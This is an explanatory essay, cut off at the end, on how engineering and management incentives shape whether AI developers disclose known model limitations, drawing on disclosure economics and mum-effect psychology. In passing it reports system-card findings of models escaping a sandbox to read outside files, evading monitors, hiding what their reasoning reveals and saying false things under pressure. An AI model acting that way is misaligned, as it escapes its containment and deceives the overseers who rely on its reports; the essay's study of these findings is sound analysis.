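# How engineering and management incentives shape the disclosure of known AI model limitations

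## Known limitations, the documents that report them, and who writes those documents

A known limitation of an artificial intelligence (AI) model is a failure or weakness that at least one person at the company that built it has observed or has good evidence for. For example, if a tester hears a speech model occasionally play a burst of unrequested music, that is a known limitation. Developers publish some of what they know in documents that range from a two-page card to a report of more than two hundred pages. The rest stays in test logs, chat messages and the memories of staff. Buyers and users mostly see only the published documents. Several people influence what goes into them, and their aims may include meeting a launch date, reaching a sales target, limiting legal risk or protecting a researcher's reputation.

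### What counts as known

A limitation is known if at least one person at the developer has evidence of it. A failure that one engineer has seen and told nobody about is therefore known, even if the chief executive has never heard of it. If nobody at the developer has evidence of a flaw yet, it is unknown, and only more testing can reveal it, because even a strict disclosure rule cannot bring out a flaw that nobody has found.

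It is hard to tell from outside a company when an unknown flaw becomes a known limitation. In the February 4, 2026 entry of its *Model Release Notes*, which list model changes for users, OpenAI reported that a change on January 10 had unintentionally reduced the time GPT-5.2 spent reasoning at its "Extended" setting. OpenAI restored the old level. Someone noticed the flaw during those twenty-five days, but OpenAI doesn't say when.

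Developers also withhold some findings on purpose, such as a working recipe for getting past a model's safeguards, because publishing them would help an attacker. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, calls this the "transparency-security trade-off": the openness that lets outsiders hold a company to account also helps people who would exploit what they read. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, lists four grounds for redaction (removing text from the public version of a report) in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. The grounds are legal obligations, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy. Only the public safety ground addresses findings that would help an attacker. Intellectual property includes "confidential business information", a broad phrase, and the list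 of grounds is open-ended.

Anthropic promises to disclose that each redaction exists, so readers know that something has been withheld and can ask about it, whereas a finding left out entirely leaves no such trace. In the contents list of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, its first under version 3 of the policy, one appendix has a redaction note in place of a title.

### The documents and their readers

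The model card is the shortest of the documents. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed a record of one or two pages to accompany any released model. They argued that systematic errors came to light only after a model was in use and the people it failed had spoken up, as happened with commercial face-recognition software that worked poorly for darker-skinned women. Their template covers limitations in several sections. The section on intended use also lists unsuitable uses, much like warning labels on food and toys. Test results are reported for each group, so that a good average doesn't hide a bad result for one of them. The last section, "Caveats and Recommendations", covers remaining concerns, such as a group missing from the test data. In a sample card for a smile detector, they warned against using it to read emotions and showed that a much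 larger share of its "smiling" classifications were wrong for older men than for other groups.

Mitchell and colleagues intended model cards for a wide range of readers, including engineers, buyers, policymakers and people affected by a model's decisions. They thought developers might also benefit from being open, since better-informed users can choose the model that suits them. But they acknowledged that a card's usefulness and accuracy depend on "the integrity of the creator(s)", and they doubted that standards would soon be strict enough to prevent misleading cards, whether intentional or not. Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej found in *Model Cards Revisited* (2025) that developers focus on capability and reliability and neglect matters such as fairness.

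A system card is a longer report on a model and its safeguards, which the developer publishes at release. People use the two names loosely, and many "model cards" now discuss whole systems. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two sets of safeguards, runs to more than 200 pages. Anthropic reports several weaknesses in the summary. Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, more often following instructions to say things it knows are false when it judges the harm to be low. It also accepts claims of authority that it cannot check somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 does, and it may be harder to monitor.

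Companies publish summaries because few customers will read two hundred pages. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its model GPT-6 Astra has seven points. Five report improvements or added monitoring, and one reports a dangerous level of hacking skill along with the measures taken against it. The remaining point, fifth on the list, reports a decline. Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling what its written reasoning reveals, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors in tests that told it to try. Samadi (2026), in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, compared eight release documents from four developers and describes what readers lose when findings are condensed in this way. OpenAI gave an earlier model, GPT-4o, an overall risk rating of "medium", and a reader may well remember that label but forget which test produced it or under what conditions.

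A risk report is a periodic assessment of the severe risks from all of a developer's models, including some that only its own staff use, whereas a system card covers one release. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months and gives the complete text to at least 200 employees, who can then object if the public version omits too much. Because risk reports are limited to severe risks, they are not meant to cover a problem such as a model inventing legal citations, which matters a great deal to a law firm but is not catastrophic.

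Ordinary users are more likely to see release notes, which describe what has changed in a new version. When OpenAI updated ChatGPT's voice mode in June 2025, it listed faults from its own testing under the heading "Known Limitations". These were unexpected shifts in tone and pitch and, rarely, sounds resembling advertisements, gibberish or background music. None of the entries from August 2025 to August 2026 has a similar heading. They still mention limitations, but usually when announcing a fix, so users tend to learn of a fault only after OpenAI has addressed it. In March 2026, OpenAI announced that an update to GPT-5.3 Instant reduced "teaser-style phrasing".

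Programmers who build products on a model use the developer documentation, which tends to be more concrete because its readers will discover the limitations anyway. Anthropic's *Vision*, for example, is a guide to sending images to Claude. *Visual Intelligence in Claude*, an introduction to the same features by the software vendor Stream, reports warnings from Anthropic's documentation that a programmer can act on: the model's counts of objects are approximate, the positions it gives are inexact, and it can make mistakes on rotated, very small or low-quality images.

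The customer contract, written for lawyers and purchasing departments, is the least specific of these documents. In its terms for schools, Anthropic makes the customer responsible for judging whether outputs suit the purpose, and warns that factual assertions "may be false, incomplete, misleading" or out of date. Its 2024 terms included the same warning. The clause settles who bears the loss if an output is wrong, but because it stays the same from model to model, a buyer can't use it to tell one model's weaknesses from another's.

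A limitation can therefore be public in one document but invisible to the person it affects. In the original *System Card* for Claude Fable 5, which a reader copied into a forum thread, Anthropic disclosed that it had made the model less effective at helping to develop advanced language models, and that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user". A customer who ran into the limit would have received weaker answers without notice, and could have learned why only from the card. Anthropic reversed the decision within two days. The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), dated June 11, refers to the earlier passage as describing the "initial version" of the safeguards.

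### Five steps from a test to a reader

If a tester at an imaginary company hears a phantom jingle like the ones OpenAI described, five things have to happen before a customer reads about it. Anthropic's policy names the people who draft and approve a risk report but doesn't specify what the company pays or promotes them for, so the incentives given here are inferred from the nature of each job.

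An engineer or a member of an evaluation team is usually the first to observe a fault, but sometimes an outsider is. A testing partner, for example, saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a weakness in its sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain it) and read files outside. Researchers have a reason to look hard for faults because a striking discovery raises their professional standing. The engineers who train the model gain from benchmark scores, so they have a reason to focus on what the benchmarks measure. Tests also cost money. Anthropic states in the Fable 5.1 card that for some models that do not push the frontier it may omit the most laborious investigations, such as trials of how much a model helps people with a dangerous task, because the results are unlikely to change its assessment. This is a sensible way to spend a budget, but it means that something unexpected in one of those models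 could go undiscovered.

The tester then has to record the jingle in a bug tracker or a test report, but has little incentive to do so. The sound occurred once in several hundred calls, the tester can't reproduce it on demand, and other tests are due by Friday. Colleagues may respect a careful entry, but the manager sees whether the test plan is done.

The next step is escalation, which means passing the finding to someone with the authority to delay, change or document a release. The team lead usually does this. The lead is responsible for the launch date and has a reputation for good judgement to protect, since someone who has raised three false alarms is taken less seriously the fourth time. The lead can have respectable reasons to wait for more evidence, or to include the jingle in a line about "minor audio issues".

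A manager decides whether to delay the release, repair the limitation, disclose it, or treat it as too small to mention. That last judgement is often correct, but the manager is rewarded for launches, sales and the model's place in public rankings, all of which favour leaving the limitation out. Senior leaders decide about the gravest risks. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the Responsible Scaling Policy, give final approval to a risk report. They receive internal criticism along with the draft, so they don't rely on the drafters to report objections. Anthropic acknowledges that work towards its safety goals can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities".

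Internal subject experts write Anthropic's risk reports, and their standing among their peers depends on getting the science right. Release notes and launch posts are more likely to come from product and communications staff, who benefit when the launch succeeds. Lawyers review all of these documents, and a vague general warning is a comfortable compromise for them because both disclosure and silence can carry legal risk. A precise admission may help a future plaintiff, but silence about a known fault may help the plaintiff more, and some laws now require certain disclosures.

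Now give every step a pass rate of 80%, a figure chosen purely for illustration. Of 100 flaws that testing could have found, testers observe 80. They record 64 of these, team leads escalate 51, managers choose to disclose 41, and writers get 33 into print:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33

Two thirds of the flaws never reach the reader, even though nobody set out to hide anything and each person did the right thing four times out of five. The reader learns about only 41% of the known limitations, meaning the 80 flaws that somebody saw. For 80 of the 100 flaws to reach the reader, every step would have to pass on about 96%.

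Real rates will differ from step to step. Four steps at 95% and one at 40% also give about 33%, so an outsider could not tell from the share of findings published whether a company loses a few at every step or most of them at one manager. A second reporting route helps in either case. If a finding could travel by two independent routes, each with a 33% chance of success, the chance that at least one delivered it would be 1 − 0.67², or about 55%. The gain shrinks when the routes share a step, as they do if the same manager decides at the end of both. The arithmetic also treats all findings alike, which is probably its most optimistic assumption. If findings that threaten a sale pass less easily than harmless ones, the third that customers read about will make the model's limitations look less serious than they are.

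### Three ways to lose a finding

In the example, 20 of the 67 missing flaws are missing because nobody looked, or nobody looked in the right place. Something similar seems to have happened at Anthropic, which disclosed in August 2026 that its classifiers, the automatic filters that screen for dangerous requests, had had a gap for eleven months. According to the blog commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company had not noticed the gap earlier. If so, it was not concealing the gap during those months.

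Another 29 were not passed up. Someone saw the flaw, but it went unrecorded or never reached a person with authority, so the company's leaders can honestly deny knowing about it. The last 18 were not published even though a person with authority knew about them, whether because of a redaction, a judgement that the flaw was trivial, or a wish to protect the launch.

A customer cannot tell these cases apart, because in all of them the card has no entry. Experiments, surveys, and the records of hotlines and dissent procedures mainly provide evidence about what people fail to report upward. Official investigations and company incident reports can trace a single finding through all five steps, but usually only after something has gone wrong. Economic models give reasons why a company would withhold what it knows. Audits of published documents measure what is missing but do not establish whether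 anybody knew it, while reviewers with inside access can compare the internal evidence with the published text.

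## Economic models of why bad news is withheld

The economic theory of disclosure starts with the optimistic result that a seller whose claims buyers can check should end up telling them everything, including faults. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) illustrates this with boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples, but only the seller knows the exact number. The seller may leave the box unlabeled or give it any label that is true. Buyers will take "at least six" to mean exactly six, because a seller with seven apples would have written seven and charged more. They will likewise assume that an unlabeled box is empty. The seller therefore gains nothing by being vague and writes the true number.

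Milgrom (1981) proved in *Good News and Bad News* that when a salesman can conceal any of several pieces of data about a product but cannot misreport them, the buyer's best attitude is "extreme skepticism". This means assuming that anything left out is unfavourable.

Suppose product quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and buyers pay what they expect a product to be worth. If every seller stays silent, buyers pay the average, 0.5. Sellers with quality above 0.5 then do better by disclosing it, which leaves the silent sellers with an average of 0.25. Sellers above 0.25 then disclose too, the average falls to 0.125, and so on until only the worst seller has no reason to disclose. Economists call this unravelling. If it worked for AI models, buyers would treat a gap in a model card as if the developer had reported the worst possible result, and no law would be needed to fill it. Grossman concluded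 that such a law adds nothing where disclosure is free, but warned readers to treat the conclusion with "extreme caution" where it is not.

### Where the argument fails for AI models

The result needs several assumptions, and most of them fit AI models badly.

- The seller knows the product's quality, and buyers know that the seller knows. A developer may never have tested for a particular fault, and customers usually can't find out whether it did. This does the most damage to the argument.
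- Anyone can check the seller's statements afterwards for free. A customer can rerun a public benchmark on a released model, but measuring how often a voice model plays phantom music might take thousands of calls. Checks before release need the developer's cooperation. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes outside evaluators who depend on access that companies grant voluntarily, and who therefore have a reason to stay on good terms with them.
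- The seller never lies. Laws against fraud go some way towards securing this for precise statements, but they do less about a phrase like "minor audio issues".
- Disclosure costs nothing. Some details help attackers, and *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) warns that developers may also be reluctant to publish stress tests that make their safeguards look inadequate.
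- Buyers know what to ask about. Li, Peitz and Zhao (2014), in *Information Disclosure and Consumer Awareness*, modelled a monopolist some of whose customers have never thought of a possible defect. The more of these customers there are, the less likely the firm is to disclose, since a warning would only alert them to the problem.
- Buyers draw the right conclusion from a gap. They are often too generous, according to the laboratory study described in Public Citizen's *Study suggests consumers assume product quality may be higher than it is*.
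- All buyers agree on what is better. Grossman assumed identical consumers. But a model that refuses most medical questions may suit a school and be useless to a clinic, so there is no single worst case for buyers to assume.

Grossman also assumed that the seller would never deal with the same buyer again, to give the seller the strongest possible reason to stay silent. AI companies need customers to renew, so in this respect they have more reason to be frank than Grossman's seller.

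If unravelling fails, buyers have to judge unlabelled systems by their average value. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) models a buyer who knows what share of AI systems on the market are poor but not which ones. Suppose a good system is worth 100 to this buyer, a poor one is worth 20, and 30% are poor. An unlabelled system is then worth 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 20 = 76 on average, so the buyer will pay 70 for it, even though there is a 30% chance that it is worth only 20.

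Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only some of the findings. If a seller has 20 test results and the buyer will read only five, the seller shows the best five, and a sensible buyer assumes that the other 15 are no better than the worst one shown. The buyer can infer this only by knowing that there were 20 results, and readers of a system card don't know how many there were unless the developer tells them. OpenAI's seven-point overview of GPT-6 Astra does not quite fit the prediction, because it used one of its points to report a decline.

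For products too complicated to describe, Grossman suggested warranties. A promise to pay if the product fails costs little to the maker of a reliable one but a lot to the maker of a bad one, so buyers should be suspicious of anyone who offers less than full cover. This reasoning probably shouldn't make schools suspicious of Anthropic's terms, which leave the customer to judge whether outputs are suitable. Grossman's argument requires that the buyer has no influence over whether the product fails, and a language model's failures depend heavily on what the user asks. Bar-Gill and Porat (2017) add in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* that a full warranty may leave the seller with risks that the buyer could bear more easily.

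*Three Ceilings* (2026), an analysis of liability in markets for expert services, concludes that disclosure cannot separate good vendors from bad ones if it costs both the same. It therefore treats system cards as only a partial substitute for liability. Sellers can also influence what there is to disclose by choosing the test. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) found that simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate when sellers make that choice. A pass is easy to advertise and does not reveal how narrowly the product passed.

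### A seller who might not know

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why company managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without changing the company's future earnings. His best-known answer is that investors can't distinguish a manager who is hiding something from one who has nothing to report. Similarly, when a model card doesn't mention a fault, readers can't tell whether the developer is hiding one or has none to report.

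In a variation of this model, qualities are still spread evenly from 0 to 1, but each seller knows its own quality only with probability p. The others have not tested and have nothing to disclose. A seller who knows its quality publishes it if it is above some cut-off x and stays silent if it is below. A seller at the cut-off must be indifferent between the two, so x must equal the price buyers pay for a product of undisclosed quality, which is the average quality of all such products.

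Two groups are silent. Sellers who don't know their quality make up a share 1 − p of the market and average 1/2. Sellers who know and are hiding make up a share p·x, because a fraction x of those who know fall below the cut-off, and they average x/2. The average over both groups is

x = [p·x·(x/2) + (1 − p)·(1/2)] / [p·x + (1 − p)]

Multiplying out and collecting terms gives

p·x²/2 + (1 − p)·x − (1 − p)/2 = 0

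If half the sellers know their quality, the cut-off x is 0.414. The unravelling begins as before but soon stops. Buyers first assume that silent sellers have an average quality of 0.5, so informed sellers above that level disclose their quality. The average quality of silent sellers then drops only to 0.417, because so many of them don't know their quality, and it settles at 0.414 after one more round. If 90% of sellers know their quality, the cut-off is 0.240. Sellers can therefore hide less when buyers expect them to have tested their quality.

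| Share of sellers who know their quality (p) | Cut-off for silence (x) | Sellers hiding a known result, per 100 | Share of silent sellers who are hiding something |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.414 | 21 | 29% |
| 75% | 0.333 | 25 | 50% |
| 90% | 0.240 | 22 | 68% |
| 99% | 0.091 | 9 | 90% |

As testing spreads, each informed seller hides less (second column), but there are more informed sellers, so the number of concealed results (third column) rises at first and falls substantially only when nearly everyone tests. Buyers, however, get steadily better at interpreting silence. If half the sellers test, a blank entry probably means the seller has no result to report, but if 99% test, it is strong evidence that the seller is hiding a bad one.

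For an AI model, p varies by type of fault. Everyone assumes that a frontier developer has run the well-known benchmarks, so a missing score stands out. Few customers would assume that anyone had tested for phantom jingles, so a developer that found one could stay silent without raising much suspicion. Dye's theory therefore suggests a modest reform in which developers publish a complete list of the tests they ran, even if they keep some results private. Readers would then know that the developer had a result for every test on the list, which would move p close to 1 for those tests.

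The theory also predicts which faults buyers will hear about. Sellers with middling results disclose them, because buyers pay more for a product with a mediocre result than for one whose seller says nothing. Sellers with the worst results stay silent. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) includes a simple version in which a sender may have good signals, bad signals or none. Senders with good signals disclose them, and senders with only bad ones pretend to have no evidence. A model card that lists many moderate limitations may therefore still omit the serious ones.

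### Why a duty to disclose can discourage testing

So far p has been fixed, but a company chooses how much to test. That choice depends on what it will be required to do with the results.

Suppose that half the sellers can test for less than 0.17 and that no law requires them to publish the results. A seller who tests can stay silent after a bad result and get 0.414, or publish a good result and get the true quality, for an average of 0.586. A seller who doesn't test gets 0.414. The test is worth the difference, 0.17, so half the sellers run it. If the law instead requires sellers to publish every result, and the authorities can enforce it, silence shows that a seller hasn't tested, and buyers pay 0.5. A seller who tests gets the true quality, which also averages 0.5, so nobody will run the test if it costs anything.

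Sellers may avoid testing their products even when testing is free, as Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) showed in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*. In their model, a seller with no duty to disclose can't credibly claim ignorance, because buyers suspect that it ran the test and disliked the result. The seller therefore tests and discloses. If it must disclose whatever it finds, buyers can believe its claim of ignorance, so it can avoid reporting bad results by not testing.

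In the example, the lost testing is no loss to anyone else, because the tests only moved money between sellers. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, concluded on similar grounds that sellers test too much when they may hide the results, and that they should have a duty to disclose. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, reached a less definite conclusion. In their model, people use the information to decide whether to buy a product that might hurt them. A duty to disclose lets buyers use everything the firm knows, but it also leads the firm to learn less. If the firm may keep quiet, it runs more tests and publishes more good news, and more people buy products that are in fact safe. This gain can outweigh the harm from hidden bad news, but it does not always do so.

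For AI models, a duty to disclose is probably better than voluntary disclosure, at least for serious faults. Bad news is often the most valuable thing a buyer can learn. A law firm that knows a model invents citations can check them. A developer that is allowed to keep quiet will publish little bad news, however much it tests. But a duty to disclose discourages testing enough that it works better alongside a duty to test. Polinsky and Shavell note that if the government could perfectly regulate testing, it should require firms to disclose what they learn. In practice, regulators know too little to specify every test. American rules, for example, require bicycle makers to test brakes with a 150-pound rider but not with a heavier one.

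Developers often suspect what a test will show before they run it. Bar-Gill and Porat give the example of a homeowner who suspects that there is water under the foundations. If the law requires sellers to share a surveyor's report, an owner with good reason to worry may decide not to commission one, so as to look like an owner who never thought of getting a survey. Meanwhile, owners of sound houses pay for surveys they don't need, to avoid looking like the worried owners. For an AI company, this suggests that developers are most likely to skip the tests that somebody on the team expects the model to fail.

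Bar-Gill and Porat propose requiring disclosure after the sale. Sellers would have less to fear from a test than if they had to tell buyers beforehand, and buyers would still learn of a water problem in time to treat it. A developer could similarly send known limitations to customers once they have signed, but customers on monthly subscriptions can leave, so the developer would still have much of the original fear. Bar-Gill and Porat also point out that a right to silence is fragile. A seller loses it if a buyer asks, "Did you investigate and get bad news?" and the law requires a truthful answer. Large customers can ask a developer that question before they sign. They lose nothing by asking, and a refusal to answer would itself be informative.

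Polinsky and Shavell find that buyers don't need warnings under strict liability, where the maker pays for any harm however careful it was, because buyers will be compensated and the price will reflect the danger. Buyers lack this protection under contracts that leave the loss with the customer. Liability can also discourage disclosure if publishing a risk exposes a company to lawsuits. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) wanted legal safe harbours for anyone who discloses a risk before a fix exists, because people may otherwise have strong reasons to suppress what they know.

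A house has so many possible defects that it makes sense to require the seller to name the known ones instead of certifying that each part is sound. But Grossman also worried that, under a broad duty to disclose, a seller who fears lawsuits would disclose "an enormous amount of information", much of it irrelevant, and the buyer would struggle to find the part that matters. Readers of a 200-page AI system card may have the same difficulty.

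### What the engineer gains by speaking

All of these theories treat the seller as one person who knows everything the company knows. In a real company, the tester knows about the limitation, the manager has the authority to disclose it, and the company pays them for different things.

Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied workers who divide their effort between a task that the employer can measure and one that it can't. Suppose an engineer can spend an hour either raising a benchmark score or writing up odd failures, and takes enough pride in careful notes to value an hour spent on them at 5. With no bonus, the engineer writes the notes. If an extra hour on the benchmark earns a bonus of 6, the engineer works on the benchmark instead, even if the company loses 100 without the notes. The bonus discourages record-keeping, though nobody intended it to,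 because it makes the engineer's time more valuable elsewhere.

In economic models of jobs with several tasks, an employer who cares about an unmeasured task may do best to offer no bonus for the measured one. The employer can also split the job, so that the people who write up failures have no benchmark bonus to chase. Paying for each recorded fault would again reward what is easy to measure. Bug reports are easy to count but their importance is hard to measure, so employees would soon file many trivial ones.

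Managers often judge a finding by comparing it with their own opinion. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, showed that this distorts reports even if the manager wants the truth. A manager who can't observe the quality of work directly may reward a worker whose findings match what the manager has found independently. Suppose a tester measures a failure rate of 5% but has heard that the manager expects about 1%. If pay depends on how close the reported rate is to the manager's figure, the tester gains by reporting 3%, or by choosing a definition of failure that produces 3%. Managers at each level can make the same adjustment when they report to their own superiors.

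The tester distorts the figure only because they have some idea of what the manager thinks. Without that, they would do best to report 5%. Managers can therefore help by keeping their expectations to themselves until the results are in, or by judging testers against what later happens to users. Prendergast's own remedy is to tie pay less closely to the manager's assessment, but testers would then work less hard, so a firm may have to choose between effort and candor.

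Levitt and Snyder (1997), in *Is No News Bad News?*, studied workers who see trouble coming before their boss does. Suppose an engineer will receive 10 if a launch succeeds and nothing if it fails or never happens. Testing has gone badly, and the engineer privately puts the chance of success at 40%. The expected payoff from staying silent is 0.4 × 10 = 4, so a warning that stops the launch must be worth at least 4 to the engineer, whether in money, reputation, thanks or the relief of having spoken.

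The company has to set the reward without knowing the engineer's estimate. If a failed launch would cost it as much as a successful one would earn, it wants to hear from anyone who thinks success less likely than not, so it must offer 5. But an engineer who gives the launch a 10% chance would have spoken up for 1 and now collects 5 as well. This makes it fairly comfortable to work on a project in deep trouble, which weakens the reason to keep projects out of trouble. Cancelling a project also means the company never sees its result, which is the best evidence of how well people worked on it. Levitt and Snyder found that an employer may do better by committing in advance to let some doubtful projects continue. A sensible company may therefore accept some silence about bad launches in return for effort.

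The sums get worse if managers ignore warnings. Suppose that speaking up costs the engineer 1 in goodwill and that the manager stops the launch only half the time, paying the reward only when it stops. A warning is then worth half the reward, plus half of the original 4, minus 1. To match silence, the reward must be 6:

0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 4 − 1 = 4

If the manager always acted, 5 would have been enough. A smaller launch bonus helps in every case. Cutting it from 10 to 5 reduces the value of the original silence to 2.

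An engineer loses much less by adding a limitation to the model card than by stopping the launch. If a frank line lowers the chance of a successful launch from 40% to 37%, the engineer's expected bonus falls by 0.3, which a modest professional conscience can outweigh. On these figures, a company with large launch bonuses could still publish honest cards, provided that a fault leads to a line on the card and not to a cancelled launch. Staff who expect every disclosed fault to start an argument over the release date will treat adding that line as equivalent to stopping the launch.

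### When acting on a report exposes the reporter

Levitt and Snyder's engineer bargains with an employer who wants the warning, but a tester may also face a manager who wants to bury it and can retaliate. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2019), in *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, showed why promising to investigate every report can fail in this situation. If an investigation follows every report and happens at no other time, the manager can infer from it that somebody reported, and on a small team only one person may have been able to. The manager can then threaten to punish that person whenever an investigator turns up. The threat keeps the tester quiet, so the manager never has to carry it out.

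One proposed solution is to make the company's response to reports partly unpredictable. Suppose a company has 100 teams with one tester each, and 30 testers report a concealed fault. The company reviews 80% of the teams with a report and 20% of those without, which makes 24 reviews prompted by reports and 14 chosen at random. A reviewed manager who blamed the tester would be right 63% of the time, compared with 100% if only reports led to reviews.

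The tester also has less to lose by reporting. Under the old rule, the manager punished every tester who reported and none who stayed silent. Now a tester who reports has an 80% chance of being punished, and one who stays silent has a 20% chance, so reporting raises the risk by 60 percentage points instead of 100. The manager has to punish some testers who kept quiet, which uses up resources and gives testers less reason to obey.

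This protection requires the company to deliberately ignore six reports, which will look terrible if one of them turns out to be serious. Another 14 reviews go to teams where nobody complained, although some of those may find faults that a frightened tester kept back. For a fault that could hurt people, it would be safer to review every reported team and raise the number of random reviews. The calculation also holds only if the reviews look alike. If an investigator asks about a test that only one person ran, random reviews of other teams won't hide the source.

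In this theory, receiving few hotline reports is weak evidence that there is little to report, because successful intimidation also keeps the number low. If a company introduces random reviews and the number of reports rises, that may well be good news.

### Motives the theories leave out

These theories assume that people pursue their own advantage, estimate the odds correctly and know exactly what they are hiding. Conscience can be included as a number, as it was for the engineer, but it adds nothing to the explanation unless somebody measures it separately. Otherwise, we can say it was worth more than 4 if the engineer warns and less if not, so the theory fits either outcome. The theories also leave out the team lead who sincerely comes to believe that a fault is trivial because the launch is close. That person isn't weighing silence against a reward, so a larger reward for warnings may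 have no effect.

The theories also do not establish how often any of this happens. They predict the direction of an effect, for example that bigger launch bonuses should lead to fewer warnings, but its size depends on quantities that outsiders rarely see, such as the share of faults a company tests for or how much its engineers think a warning would hurt them. A blank line in a model card is consistent with nearly all of the theories, and some of their remedies conflict. A stricter duty to publish would help if the company is hiding a result, but could make matters worse if it is avoiding the test.

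## Experiments on passing on bad news

In the economic models, people keep quiet about a fault because they would lose something by speaking up. Psychologists have found that people also hold back bad news when they did nothing to cause it and gain nothing obvious by staying silent, a tendency they call the mum effect.

Rosen and Tesser ran one of the first tests in 1970, which Head, Griffin and Bateman (1984) describe in *Media Selection for the Delivery of Good and Bad News*. While each of 36 participants worked on a dummy task, an experimenter came in and announced that an absent participant should phone home for some good or bad news. The experimenters then left, and an actor playing the absent participant walked in. All but one participant mentioned the message. Of those who had heard the news was good, 82% also told the actor so, but only 26% of those who had heard it was bad did, even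 though the actor asked whether they knew anything else about the call.

Almost everyone passed on the message, but they left out that the news was bad. A team lead might similarly report "some audio feedback" when a tester has heard a phantom jingle.

In a 1972 follow-up, also described by Head and colleagues, participants could pass news on to either the person it concerned or a bystander. When talking to a bystander, 85% explained whether the news was good or bad. When talking to the person concerned, everyone passed on good news but only half passed on bad news. If engineers behave similarly, a tester may talk freely about a fault at lunch but not mention it to the manager whose launch it threatens.

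These participants had no duty to deliver the message, whereas testers are paid to report what they find. A duty seems to help, but it doesn't remove the reluctance. *On the Hesitation to Share Bad News* (Dibble, 2008) cites a study in which staff at an agency for disabled people took longer to communicate decisions to refuse aid than decisions to grant it. At an AI company, a short delay can matter as much as silence, because if a manager learns of a fault a week after launch, it is too late to include it in the model card.

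Dibble also ran experiments with live pairs, in which 165 participants told a friend or a stranger the result of a fake test. They waited longer before giving a low score, and they questioned the test's validity only when the score was low. Engineers often have good reason to doubt a benchmark, but if they examine it only after a bad result, they will miss the good results that are also doubtful. In another of Dibble's experiments, 114 participants delivered high, medium or low scores. The lower the score, the longer they waited and the more reluctant they were, which suggests that people dislike giving bad news and aren't merely eager to give good news.

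### Whom the silence protects

People may withhold bad news to spare the listener or to protect themselves, and the remedy depends on the motive. Dibble (2017), in *It's More Than Self-Presentation*, asked students to imagine they had glimpsed a close friend's exam score, on which the friend's graduation depended. Among the 309 students in the analysis, average reluctance to share the score was 5.44 on a seven-point scale if the friend had failed and 2.27 if the friend had passed. It made no difference whether the friend asked in person, by text or by email. Fear of distressing the friend predicted reluctance far better than fear of blame did.

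Earlier experiments, mostly with strangers, had suggested that people hesitate to pass on bad news because they fear looking bad. That fear has some basis. In 11 experiments by Leslie John and colleagues, described in the magazine The Psychologist, people negatively judged messengers who plainly had no control over the news.

Testers probably worry about their own standing and also want to spare the colleagues who spent six months training the model. An anonymous channel would help only with the first motive, since an anonymous report upsets those colleagues as much as a signed one.

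Testers don't know the customers, but they may still be reluctant to give them bad news. *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown* describes an experiment in which researchers left postcards on public transport in five European cities, as if someone had lost them. Finders returned more cards with good news than cards with bad news, but only when the message was important, and not in Madrid.

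Written reports may convey bad news better than conversations. According to Dibble's 2017 paper, Sussman and Sproull (1999) found that people gave bad news more thoroughly and with less distortion by email. But when Head and colleagues had 35 students play middle managers passing budget decisions on to subordinates, the students delivered bad news face to face significantly more often than by phone or memo. Telling people in person may be kinder, but it leaves no written record for whoever writes a model card. Unlike these students, who were reporting downwards, a tester has to report upwards.

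### Blame and deadlines in software projects

Mark Keil and several co-authors have studied the mum effect in software projects, which are closer to the work of an AI company. In *Overcoming the Mum Effect in IT Project Reporting*, Park, Im and Keil (2008) looked at how responsibility for a defect and the shortage of time to fix it influence whether an employee reports it to management. They concluded that employees can be more likely to report bad news when an outside vendor is responsible, provided the vendor can't hide the problem entirely.

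In *Reporting bad news on software projects*, Keil, Im and Mähring treat the chance to blame someone else as a way of saving face. They point out that people save face differently in different cultures, so a result from one country may not hold in another.

An AI developer trains its own models, so its engineers usually can't blame a vendor. They should find it fairly easy to tell managers about a phantom jingle traced to a purchased set of recordings, but harder if it was traced to a colleague's decision about the training data, even though customers would hear the same sound. Testers could describe the fault and leave the cause to someone else, so that a report doesn't start out as an accusation. Park and colleagues did not test that remedy.

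Park and colleagues suggest that managers may get more reports by stressing how little time is left to correct defects before delivery. The evidence for this seems weaker than the evidence on blame. In an earlier conference paper, *Overcoming the Mum Effect in IT Project Reporting* (2006), the chance to shift blame affected willingness to report both directly and indirectly, but time urgency affected it only indirectly.

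Time pressure could encourage reporting, even though a busy tester has less time to write anything down. A deadline for fixing a fault gives people a reason to report it now, whereas a deadline for shipping the product gives them a reason to wait. AI companies may have little pressure to fix faults by a set date, because they can change a model after its release. A tester who expects another update next month can easily decide to leave a fault until then.

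Managers can also hear a warning and continue anyway, which researchers call the deaf effect. This limits how much a better reporting channel can help. If managers act on only half of the warnings they receive, half of the faults will go unaddressed even when testers report everything they see.

### Senders who hide and receivers who trust

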